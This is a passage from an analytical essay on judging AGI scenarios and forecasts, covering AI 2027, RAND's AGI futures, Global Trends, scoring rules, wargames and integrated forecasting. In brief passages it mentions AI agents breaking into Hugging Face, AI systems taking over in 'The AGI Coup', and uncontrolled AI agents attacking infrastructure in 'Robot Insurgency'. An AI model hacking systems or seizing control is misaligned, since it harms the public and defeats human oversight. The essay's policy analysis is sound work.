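We can roughly compare their forecasts for a superhuman coder with progress so far. The scenario reaches that milestone 23 months after publication. Lifland's median was 2030, about 62 months after publication if we take the middle of the year, which implies an average pace of 37 percent of the scenario's (23/62). Jurkovic's median of 2028 implies about 60 percent, and FutureSearch's 2033 less than 25 percent. Actual progress has been faster than all three, at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This doesn't prove that their medians were too late, because they may have expected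 most of the delay to come near the end, when the remaining problems are hardest.

Those problems, and the story's most important events, are still to come. The theft of Agent-2, the arrival of the superhuman coder and the committee's decision are all set in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the *AI 2027* team that progress could be extremely fast in 2027, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50 percent, lower than the team does. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 essay, which mostly extended ordinary trends, and has said it would be a huge achievement if the scenario looked as accurate in 2029 as the essay did in 2025.

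## Can a set of scenarios be marked right or wrong?

Nobody can give RAND's eight AGI futures a Brier score, because Pavel and colleagues assigned them no probabilities. If the world came to resemble "Cold War 2", they could say they had described it, but they could say the same if it came to resemble any of the other seven.

RAND's scenarios also have no dates, so they can't be marked wrong for not having happened yet. Suppose there is a 3 percent chance each year that an AI accident leads to a treaty restricting AGI, as in "The Corked Bottle". The chance of such a treaty within 5 years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent, and within 25 years it is about 53 percent. If there is no treaty by 2035, the scenario may still come true later.

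American intelligence analysts have the same problem. Since 1997 the National Intelligence Council has published *Global Trends* about every four years, looking up to two decades ahead. Some of its claims are easy to check, such as the 1997 prediction that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010. Whether others were right, such as the prediction of a multipolar world by 2025, depends on how their terms are defined. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) quotes Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, who urged the council to give explicit, testable probabilities. They doubted that anyone could do much better than chance when forecasting that far ahead.

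Researchers can check a set of scenarios against events if the forecasters supply probabilities and dates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. For example, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare officially that they had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. The study shows that a 25-year forecast can have a clear result, but it was small and the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, so it doesn't show that anyone could forecast AGI over the same period.

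### Why authors say accuracy is the wrong test

The National Intelligence Council says the 2040 edition of *Global Trends* is meant to give policymakers a framework for thinking, not a specific prediction. CIGI's *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order* describes five futures for world politics and treats none as more probable than another. On this view, scenarios are a form of preparation, like fire drills, and one that never happens isn't a mistake. But a set of scenarios can still be badly chosen, as when a school in a town with many fires and no earthquakes practises only for earthquakes. Judging the choice requires some idea of how likely each scenario was.

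Jon Western made a different argument in Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012). He replied to Horowitz and Tetlock that accuracy "may well be the wrong metric", since policies based on a forecast could make it come out wrong. For example, American officials might read RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing", take steps to reassure China, and so prevent a crisis over Taiwan. The scenario would then be inaccurate, but it would have been useful because it helped officials prevent the crisis.

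This can excuse a scenario only if somebody acted on it. Western himself doubted that long-range reports had much influence on policymakers, and a report with little influence can't have prevented much. Authors can also make their forecasts conditional, for example by giving a 10 percent chance of a blockade of Taiwan by 2030 if the United States keeps its current chip controls. If it dropped the controls, nobody would score the forecast.

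### How a set could earn a score

Suppose an institute publishes four scenarios for 2035. It gives them probabilities of 30, 25, 15 and 10 percent, and gives the remaining 20 percent to "none of these". If the first scenario happens, the Brier score is:

0.70² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.625

If none of the four happens, it is:

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.80² = 0.825

Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the five possibilities 20 percent would score 0.8 whatever happened. The institute does better than that if the first or second scenario happens (the second would give it 0.725), and worse in the other three cases.

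The "None of these" option is necessary because the probabilities have to cover everything that could happen. Without it, the institute would have to divide the full 100 percent among its four scenarios, and the first would rise from 30 percent to 37.5. If something else then happened, the institute would have given the real outcome no chance, and its score would be about 1.29. In practice, its staff might avoid that score by stretching the nearest scenario until it seemed to fit. The option also lets readers see how complete the institute thinks its set is, since leaving 20 percent for other outcomes is very different from leaving 70 percent.

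Exactly one of the five possibilities must also turn out to be true. RAND's scenarios would need some rewriting to meet this condition, because two of them could come true together. The United States and China could reach rough parity, as in "Cold War 2", while criminals and companies also acquired AGI, as in "The Wild Frontier".

Even a set that met all these conditions would reveal little about its authors' skill. If the institute's probabilities were exactly right, their average score would be 0.775, barely better than the 0.8 for equal weights. They would score worse than equal weights 45 percent of the time, which is the combined chance of the third scenario, the fourth, and none of the scenarios. Telling skill from luck would take many such sets, or many smaller questions with earlier dates.

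### Did the set cover what happened?

A set of scenarios without probabilities can still be judged on *coverage*, which is whether what happened falls inside the range of futures it described. This test suits the set's stated purpose, which is to describe a range. But a set that covers every possible outcome will pass whatever happens. In the OECD's four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. These cover nearly every possibility, so the set was almost certain to pass when it was published. The British government's scenarios are slightly easier to prove wrong, because all of them have AI improving substantially on the systems of mid-2026. A complete stall would show that they were too narrow.

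Statisticians solve this problem for numerical ranges by penalising width. A common rule for a range that should contain the answer 80 percent of the time adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose one company expects an oil price between $60 and $100, another expects $20 to $200, and the price is $105. The narrow range scores 40 + 10 × 5, or 90, and the wide one scores 180, so the narrow range wins although it missed. At a price of $120 it would score 240 and lose. Nobody can apply the rule to most scenario sets, because they come without a stated probability that the truth lies somewhere inside them.

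A set of scenarios can easily be too narrow. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin describe a set in which economic growth ranges from −1 to 4 percent, and ask how anyone can be sure that this range is complete. They attribute part of the problem to the usual method, in which planners start from causes they can already see and work forwards. This leaves out shocks such as natural disasters, industrial accidents and malicious rumours. They suggest also working backwards, by imagining a result worse than any in the set and asking what could have caused it.

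An edition of *Global Trends* published in 2000 failed the coverage test badly. The Washington Times (2012) reported that it mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil. Horowitz told the newspaper that analysts knew the threat from nonstate groups was growing but lacked the imagination to foresee something like September 11.

The series did better on pandemics, at least in coverage. Earlier editions had considered new diseases and even included scenarios with a pandemic. But after COVID-19, the National Intelligence Council admitted in *The COVID-19 Factor* that it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be. A grader checking for coverage would count this as a success, even though readers of those scenarios would have been poorly prepared for 2020.

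### Did the authors choose the right variables?

When planners build a set of scenarios around two main uncertainties, as RAND did, any others appear only as details. Wright and Goodwin point out that a different pair might have led to quite different scenarios. After the events, a reader can ask which differences between the scenarios mattered. If the outcome depended mainly on something that all the scenarios held constant, the planners chose their uncertainties badly, even if one scenario happens to look right.

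The National Intelligence Council commissioned academics to review its first four *Global Trends* reports. According to the council's summary, *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reports correctly predicted the direction of change, with China rising and Russia declining. But China's power grew consistently faster than they predicted, and the reviewers thought the council tended to underestimate rates of change in general. The reports assumed that the United States would stay at the centre of world politics, so they offered little help with how other countries would respond to an American decline or a decisive reassertion of American power.

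The council chose what to include in the summary, but the criticisms are specific and unflattering. Wirtz and George (2022), in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, also found several analytical biases in the edition that looked ahead to 2025. They add that scholars and intelligence officers have spent little time working out why some long-range estimates succeed and others fail.

Private companies have less reason to publish their failures. Shell's *Five years on from COVID-19* (2025) reviews the scenarios the company wrote during the pandemic, one of which was about the pursuit of wealth. Shell sees that theme in today's desire for growth and has built a new scenario on it, "Surge", prompted partly by generative AI. Finding the theme today is a weak test of the original scenario, since most governments want growth in most years. A company that writes a new scenario whenever the world changes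 will also always have a recent one that fits, so a fair grader has to use the original set.

### What has 2026 shown about RAND's assumptions?

RAND's team did not publish a list of signposts, but a few of the assumptions behind its scenarios are precise enough to compare with events so far.

In "The New '90s", foreign developers are more than a year behind when American companies create AGI. By August 2026, the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones on one measure. If AGI had arrived then, the scenario's assumption would have been wrong. The gap could still widen before AGI arrives, and public models may not show how far each country has got.

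The same scenario requires an unusually close partnership between AI companies and the American government. In February 2026 the government instead labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, until a judge intervened. A third assumption is that AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws is consistent with this, but the number found doesn't show how good AI is at fixing them. So far the evidence is mostly against "The New '90s", though none of it rules the scenario out.

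"The Corked Bottle" requires an AI incident that leads countries to sign a treaty restricting AGI and opening their data centres to international monitors. Anyone can check whether such a treaty exists, and as of early December 2026 it didn't. It is harder to judge whether the incident has happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but RAND's example of an incident is a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. One reader could conclude that the incident happened and governments ignored it, and another that it hasn't happened yet. In the scenario, both superpowers also secretly evade the treaty, which outsiders might not discover for years.

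Other assumptions are too vague to check. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" depends on "effective risk management", but Pavel and colleagues don't say how many accidents, or how serious, would count as a failure. Their four outcomes include a gain in national power for the United States or its adversaries compared with before AGI, but they don't say how to measure power. They also give no test for when AGI has arrived, so people could disagree even about when to start marking.

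Evidence against one scenario may not help a reader choose among the rest. A seven-month Chinese lag counts against "The New '90s" but is compatible with both the coalition scenario, in which the American lead grows, and "Cold War 2", in which it disappears. A useful signpost would be whether the lead is growing or shrinking, with thresholds. For example, a lag of under three months for a whole year might count as a warning of "Cold War 2". The record of *Global Trends* suggests including the time limit, because a warning can be right about the direction and still come too late.

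### Do people who use scenarios make better decisions?

*How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three ways intelligence agencies judge their analysis: whether it followed professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision maker. Riehle considers all three imperfect. People who write sets of scenarios mostly appeal to the third, so the best evidence for their work would be that people make better decisions after using it.

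The most realistic experiments took place in workshops about transport infrastructure, which can last for decades. The companies and agencies involved planned to use the results. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with people who worked in the area. Participants first judged whether to invest in various projects two to six days before the workshop, before they had seen any of its four scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016, *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*).

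Working with a scenario did not change the experts' overall confidence, but it made them favour an investment more if it proved useful in that scenario and less if it didn't. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, choices often changed dramatically and tended to become more flexible.

Flexibility is usually sensible when the future is uncertain, but the experiments couldn't show that the new choices were better, because nobody will know for decades which projects were worth building. The result also means that scenario authors can have a lot of influence over what participants choose. Suppose an institute picks four futures for variety, and a new port would be useful in three of them. Participants may come to favor the port more even if those three futures have a combined probability of only 10 percent.

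Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments, all with students, and two of them gave conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. One of the three, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in different words. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves.

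A laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a more objective measure. Participants played a business game over several rounds and had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing. Since the game rewarded switching, the study can't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon strategies that still work.

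The evidence from real organisations is weaker. Thomas Scherer reviewed more than 100 books and articles for fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*. He found good evidence for training forecasters and for statistical models, but little for *foresight*, which means scanning trends and working through scenarios. A colleague who introduced the review treated this as a reason for caution rather than for rejecting foresight, because people in the field have shown little interest in testing their methods.

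One study in his review compared how much foresight work 70 firms did in 2008 with how much they needed. Firms that did the right amount had an average profitability of 16 percent in 2015, against 10 percent for those that did somewhat too little or too much. The gap may exist because well-managed firms are better both at judging how much planning they need and at making money.

Other cases in the review are less encouraging. New Zealand's health sector produced a set of scenarios in 1997, and twenty years later participants recalled that people had discussed them briefly and then forgotten them. Researchers who studied Dutch provinces and municipalities struggled to connect foresight exercises with later policy. A year after a workshop in Mali on the future of farming, 92 percent of participants said it had helped them build relationships, but the researchers saw no obvious change in policy.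 In a more hopeful case, some of the US Coast Guard's planning from a 1998 exercise helped it adapt quickly after September 11.

Probabilities make it possible to measure the accuracy of forecasts, but they don't guarantee that anyone will use them. fp21 also cites a follow-up to the American intelligence community's forecasting tournament, which found virtually no evidence that even the most accurate forecasts reached intelligence reports, let alone policymakers.

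Success stories are especially poor evidence, because advocates of scenario planning write most of the case studies. If 100 companies each published four scenarios for the oil market, a few would probably describe the next crisis by luck, and those few would become famous. Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis may have been more than luck, but the best-known account of it comes from Wack, who helped write the scenarios. A fair test would involve choosing the sets of scenarios before anyone knew the outcome, and counting the failures too.

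Without such a record, *Global Trends* was hard to defend. In August 2025 ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, announced that it was closing the group that wrote the reports. It accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said its 2025 draft broke professional standards. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said the group was instead closed because the draft's treatment of climate change was awkward for an administration that supports fossil fuels. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, the columnist Paul Pillar defended the series by noting that earlier editions had identified the possibility of pandemics and increased migration. Those are real successes, but listing them can't show how often the reports were wrong.

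## What does each kind give a decision-maker, and can they be combined?

An official who reads a long causal story can see who will have to decide something, when, and with what information. In *AI 2027*, for example, a committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4. An official could ask who would sit on such a committee in reality, what legal powers it would have, and whether the company would have to show it the evidence. RAND's "The AGI Coup" doesn't explain how the AI systems take over, so a reader can't look for the moment when somebody could have stopped them.

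Readers of a detailed story can also find missing steps. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-2 work day and night producing artificial training data, and the model keeps improving. Marcus objected that companies can do this for mathematics and programming, where they can check the answers, but nobody knows how to produce reliable data on, say, what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. He could be this specific because the story names a mechanism. His objection still matters because many of the tasks behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration had clear right answers.

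A single scenario is less useful for judging a plan, because a plan that works in that scenario may not work in any other. Marcus, who discussed only the darker ending, complained that it leaves out the possibility of working with China. The Centre for Future Generations' set includes a scenario on that subject, "Diplomacy", so an official using the set would at least have to ask whether a plan for winning a race would also make sense if the rivals reached an agreement.

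### When the best plan for one future is a bad plan for two others

Suppose a government has three options. Under an emergency programme, it immediately hires thousands of specialists and builds secure data centres. Under a staged programme, it starts smaller and expands only if AI passes certain tests. The third option is to continue its ordinary spending. The table gives invented figures for the net benefit of each option, in billions of pounds, in three possible futures.

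| Plan | AGI before 2028 | AGI in the 2030s | AI stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme | 100 | −20 | −50 |
| Staged programme | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Ordinary spending | 0 | 30 | 20 |

Officials who plan only for AGI before 2028 will choose the emergency programme, which loses money in both of the other futures.

If they consider all three futures but have no probabilities, they need another rule. They could choose the plan whose worst result is least bad, which is ordinary spending. Or they could minimise the largest *regret*, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. The largest regret is 70 for the emergency programme, 100 for ordinary spending and 40 for the staged programme, so they would choose the staged programme. Both rules are sensible and both rule out the emergency programme, but they lead to different plans.

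Now suppose the officials give AGI before 2028 a 40 percent chance and each of the other two futures 30 percent. The emergency programme has an expected benefit of 0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 − 0.3 × 50, or 19, compared with 36 for the staged programme and 15 for ordinary spending. The staged programme has the highest expected benefit even though AGI before 2028, the future that suits the emergency programme, is the most likely of the three.

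The officials don't need an exact probability, because the staged programme is best whenever the chance of AGI before 2028 is between about 8 and 58 percent, if they split the remaining probability equally between the two slower futures. Above 58 percent, the emergency programme is best. The *AI 2027* team's estimates in November 2026 ranged from 35 to 65 percent, so its members might disagree about what to do even in this simple case.

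*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, also recommends preparing for a range of futures and argues that plans for harder futures often produce tools that are useful in easier ones. That depends on the plan. Better monitoring of AI would be useful in all three futures here, but the emergency programme's data centres would be of little use to a government if AI stalled.

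A staged programme works only if the government knows when to expand it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far off: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test for the first, but AI companies hold most of the evidence on the second. They also recommend matching each policy to the evidence that bears on it. For example, governments can adjust employment policies in response to changes in the labour market, but should base security measures on what AI can do.

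### What happened when officials played through AGI crises?

RAND also has people act out AGI scenarios, in a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, a member of the team, reported in 2025 that they had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios. In each two-hour session, 10 to 16 people advise the American president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Halfway through, they receive news that usually makes the crisis worse.

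*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". Participants first learned that China's Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed what it considered the threshold for AGI, and asked the government for support.

The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who expects AGI to improve itself within weeks sees a more urgent crisis than someone who imagines AGI as a very capable office worker. Their advice also depended on how large they thought the *first-mover advantage* was, meaning the benefit a country gets from having AGI first. Those who expected a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's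 usual procedures.

Participants who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing China down or speeding America up. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Since participants had the same scenario, these disagreements probably came largely from beliefs they already held.

The choice of scenarios could therefore affect officials' advice by changing how much time they think they would have. Officials who prepared only with the Canadian set, which leaves out AGI and goes straight to superintelligence, might act faster than those who prepared with RAND's. The players also wanted a quick way to judge whether a lead would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from self-reinforcing ones.

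In another Infinite Potential report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which an attack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI had done it, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. The government could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

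Participants looked for "no-regret" options that would be useful no matter who the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might control, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These measures are robust in the same way as the staged programme, but they left the main decision about China unresolved. Participants needed to know who was responsible before they could make that decision, and in every session some of them called for more investment in ways to identify the attacker. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible.

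These exercises are good evidence of which questions divide experienced people and what information they would want, but weaker evidence of how a government would behave. Of the 50 participants in "Robot Insurgency", 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. RAND's observers decided which issues were most important, and no comparison group discussed the same problems without a scenario.

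### Can a scenario change what it describes?

A widely read story about a race might help cause one if officials' advice depends on what they believe about a race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting a lasting first-mover advantage is dangerous because it could drive countries into an all-out race.

Marcus says this is happening with *AI 2027*. He thinks the scenario was meant to slow the race but is speeding it up in two ways. It makes AGI seem imminent, which helps AI companies raise money. It also describes conflict between America and China, which confirms the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who then give the companies more money and power. He notes that the American vice president, JD Vance, claims to have read the scenario.

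Marcus argues for these effects but doesn't measure them or identify an investor who paid more or an official who changed a policy because of the scenario. Investors also had other reasons to spend, since AI companies' revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected. Isolating the scenario's effect would take evidence such as investment documents that cite it, or a comparison of legislators who had read it with similar ones who hadn't.

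The evidence that a forecast affected its own outcome is stronger for Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that companies, investors and governments planned around the same rate of progress. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry knew that a company that missed the target would fall behind. To make an equally strong case about *AI 2027*, a critic would have to show that companies or governments had planned around it.

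One story could also push its readers in opposite directions, as an invented example shows. Two governments each choose between racing and restraint. Each gives a value of 4 to restraint by both, 3 to racing alone, 2 to a race between them, and 0 to holding back while the other races. If a government thinks the other will race with probability p, its two choices are worth:

restraint = 4(1 − p)

racing = 3(1 − p) + 2p

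Restraint is better only if p is below one third. A story that raised a government's estimate of p from 25 to 40 percent would therefore lead that government to race, and its rival might reason the same way. Marcus's argument about hawks would work like this.

But suppose the government also concludes from the story that racing could mean losing control of AI, and so subtracts 2 from both of the values it gives to racing. Racing is then worth 1 − p, and restraint is better unless the other side is certain to race. Readers of the race ending in *AI 2027* get both the message that the rival will race and the message that racing may kill everyone.

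The participants in "Two Moonshots" split in much the same way, according to whether they feared China or AI more. That makes both effects plausible, but RAND didn't assign people their beliefs at random, so the exercise can't show that changing someone's beliefs would change their advice. It also can't show which message has influenced readers of *AI 2027* more.

### How can forecasters help choose between scenarios?

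Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed combining scenarios with forecasts because each is inadequate alone. A set of scenarios can be too broad to plan for. Their example is RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Officials can hardly prepare for everything between the two. Forecasts can be too narrow. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a clash with China's navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but officials want to know how much China will threaten American interests over decades.

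Scoblic and Tetlock's solution is to give each scenario a *question cluster*, a varied group of short-term questions whose answers would indicate whether that future is approaching. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", which means that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" is too vague to pass, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" is specific enough. For the scenario "Triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10 percent in 2023. They also suggested asking when China's international television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America.

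Officials learn something from the signposts used in assumption-based planning once an event has happened. They can get an earlier warning from a question cluster, because forecasters' estimates may move first. Suppose planners think "Cold War 2" and "The New '90s" are equally likely, and ignore the other futures. They ask whether the best Chinese model will be less than three months behind the best American one, on a named test, at the end of 2027. They think a yes has a 60 percent chance if the world is heading for "Cold War 2" and a 10 percent chance if it is heading for "The New '90s", which makes 35 percent overall. By Bayes' rule, a yes would raise the chance of "Cold War 2" from 50 to 86 percent, and a no would lower it to 31 percent. If forecasters come to think that yes and no are equally likely, the planners should raise their estimate for "Cold War 2" to the midpoint of those two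 figures, about 58 percent, without waiting for the answer.

Even excellent forecasters improve only part of this calculation, because the 60 and 10 percent are the planners' own judgments about how the question relates to the two futures. Those judgments are much harder to check than the forecasts. Planners could also count the same evidence twice. If China obtained more advanced chips, for example, the forecasts for several questions in the cluster might change together. Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varied questions partly to avoid giving one sign too much weight.

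Good evidence supports the forecasting half of the proposal. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best forecasters in the American intelligence community's tournament scored 30 percent better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. But they concede that even these forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. A cluster written in 2020 could therefore cover only the first few years of a scenario for 2050. The method suits AGI scenarios set in the late 2020s better, because more of the story falls within forecasters' range.

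The forecasting journal *Foresight* reprinted the article in 2021 with six commentaries. Several commentators doubted that the two approaches could be combined under deep uncertainty, because uncertainty, unlike risk, perhaps can't be measured. In one of the six, *Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting*, Batchelor (2021) notes that the commentaries identify important obstacles to assigning probabilities to uncertain events.

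Another commentator, Fildes, later recalled a more practical objection in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, that the best forecasters' advantage was real but too small to make much difference. He suggested giving them the more modest job of checking whether a scenario still fits the facts as they emerge. He also cited research on the Syrian refugee crisis in which people who wrote better scenarios did not produce more accurate forecasts from them. If that is generally true, officials can't infer from a well-made scenario that its author forecasts well.

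Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) repeat in the abstract of their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, that combining the two modes is best because each has its strengths. Their original proposal already addresses part of the objection about uncertainty, because forecasters give probabilities only to short-term questions, never to a whole scenario. But planners still have to decide how much each answer should change their view of the scenarios.

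### Integrated strategic forecasting

Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus have turned this kind of combination into a procedure, *integrated strategic forecasting*, which has five steps:

1. Project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results agree on the topic, the aims and the period to cover.
2. They write scenarios in the usual way and break them down into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. They then turn the signals into forecasting questions and select the most useful.
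3. They arrange the questions on a map that shows which signal and driver each belongs to.
4. As forecasts come in, they use the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. If an answer is surprising or contradicts an important assumption, they reconsider the scenarios and the breakdown.
5. They brief policymakers on the updated scenarios and repeat the process in time with the policymakers' planning cycle.

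The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* defines a *driver* as something that directly influences the issue, a *sub-driver* as a narrower part of a driver, and a *signal* as a specific measure or event that shows which way a driver or sub-driver is moving.

The method's AI example is the question of how AI will change now that companies have released agents as desktop products. Metaculus's own AI drew the map for it in Radiant, which *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers* describes as an app for analysing how forecasts relate to each other. In an invented branch of such a map, one driver might be employers' willingness to let agents act without approval, and a sub-driver might be their confidence in the agents' security. A signal would be large companies withdrawing agents after a breach. The forecasting question could be whether any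 company on a given list will publicly do so before July 2027.

In the second step, the team selects questions by their *value of information*, which is how much the answer would improve a decision. In the earlier three-plan example, the government's best choice without more information is the staged programme, with an expected benefit of £36 billion. If it could learn for certain whether AGI will arrive before 2028, it would choose the emergency programme after a yes and gain £100 billion, or ordinary spending after a no and expect to gain £25 billion. Its expected benefit would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 25, or £55 billion. That is £19 billion more than the staged programme offers, so the answer is worth £19 billion. Learning only whether AI will stall would raise the expected benefit to £45 billion, so that answer is worth £9 billion. A question that couldn't change the government's plan would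 be worth nothing to it. Real forecasts are uncertain, so they are worth less than these figures.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, though officials would need to interpret the answers carefully. Suppose forecasters give a crisis over Taiwan a 10 percent chance if America and China sign an agreement on AI, and 25 percent if they don't. The two countries are more likely to sign when relations are already good, so the agreement itself might account for only some of the difference.

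The developers of integrated strategic forecasting call it exploratory, and the RAND programme that did the work has since closed. According to the archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on its platform and its predecessors, and the organisers scored 298 of 409 questions. These figures show that the organisers could attract forecasters, but not whether officials made better decisions. Scoblic and Tetlock consider organisations the greatest obstacle, because officials' daily work leaves them little time to think about the future.

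### Rival stories as a set

A set of scenarios can also form without anyone planning it, when different authors publish their own detailed stories. The prize for alternatives to *AI 2027* encouraged this, and Yitzi's slower version and David Abecassis's branch are early examples. Readers get several futures, each with a long causal account.

Comparing rival stories shows where their authors disagree. If two stories are the same until AI takes over AI research in one and runs short of chips in the other, readers know which development to watch. Sarma and colleagues trace most expert disagreement about AGI to three questions: whether current methods are enough to build it, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how fast it will improve after reaching human level. Readers could use these questions to look for gaps in a collection of stories. For example, the report describes an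 "economic skeptic", who may accept that technical progress will be fast but expects the economy to change slowly. A collection without a story from that viewpoint would omit a serious possibility.

Such gaps are likely because nobody is responsible for covering the range. Someone who expects nothing dramatic has little reason to write a 50-page scenario. Scenarios that start from *AI 2027* and change the ending keep most of its earlier events, so they may all be wrong for the same reason.

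Rival authors would be easier to compare if they all gave probabilities for the same dated questions. Suppose a reader at first gives three authors' views equal weight, and the authors give a 60, 20 and 10 percent chance that AI will do more than half of the research at a leading company by the end of 2027. If it does, the reader should change the weights to about 67, 22 and 11 percent. This assumes that one of the three views is right, so a reader who thinks all of them may be wrong should keep some weight for a future nobody has written about.
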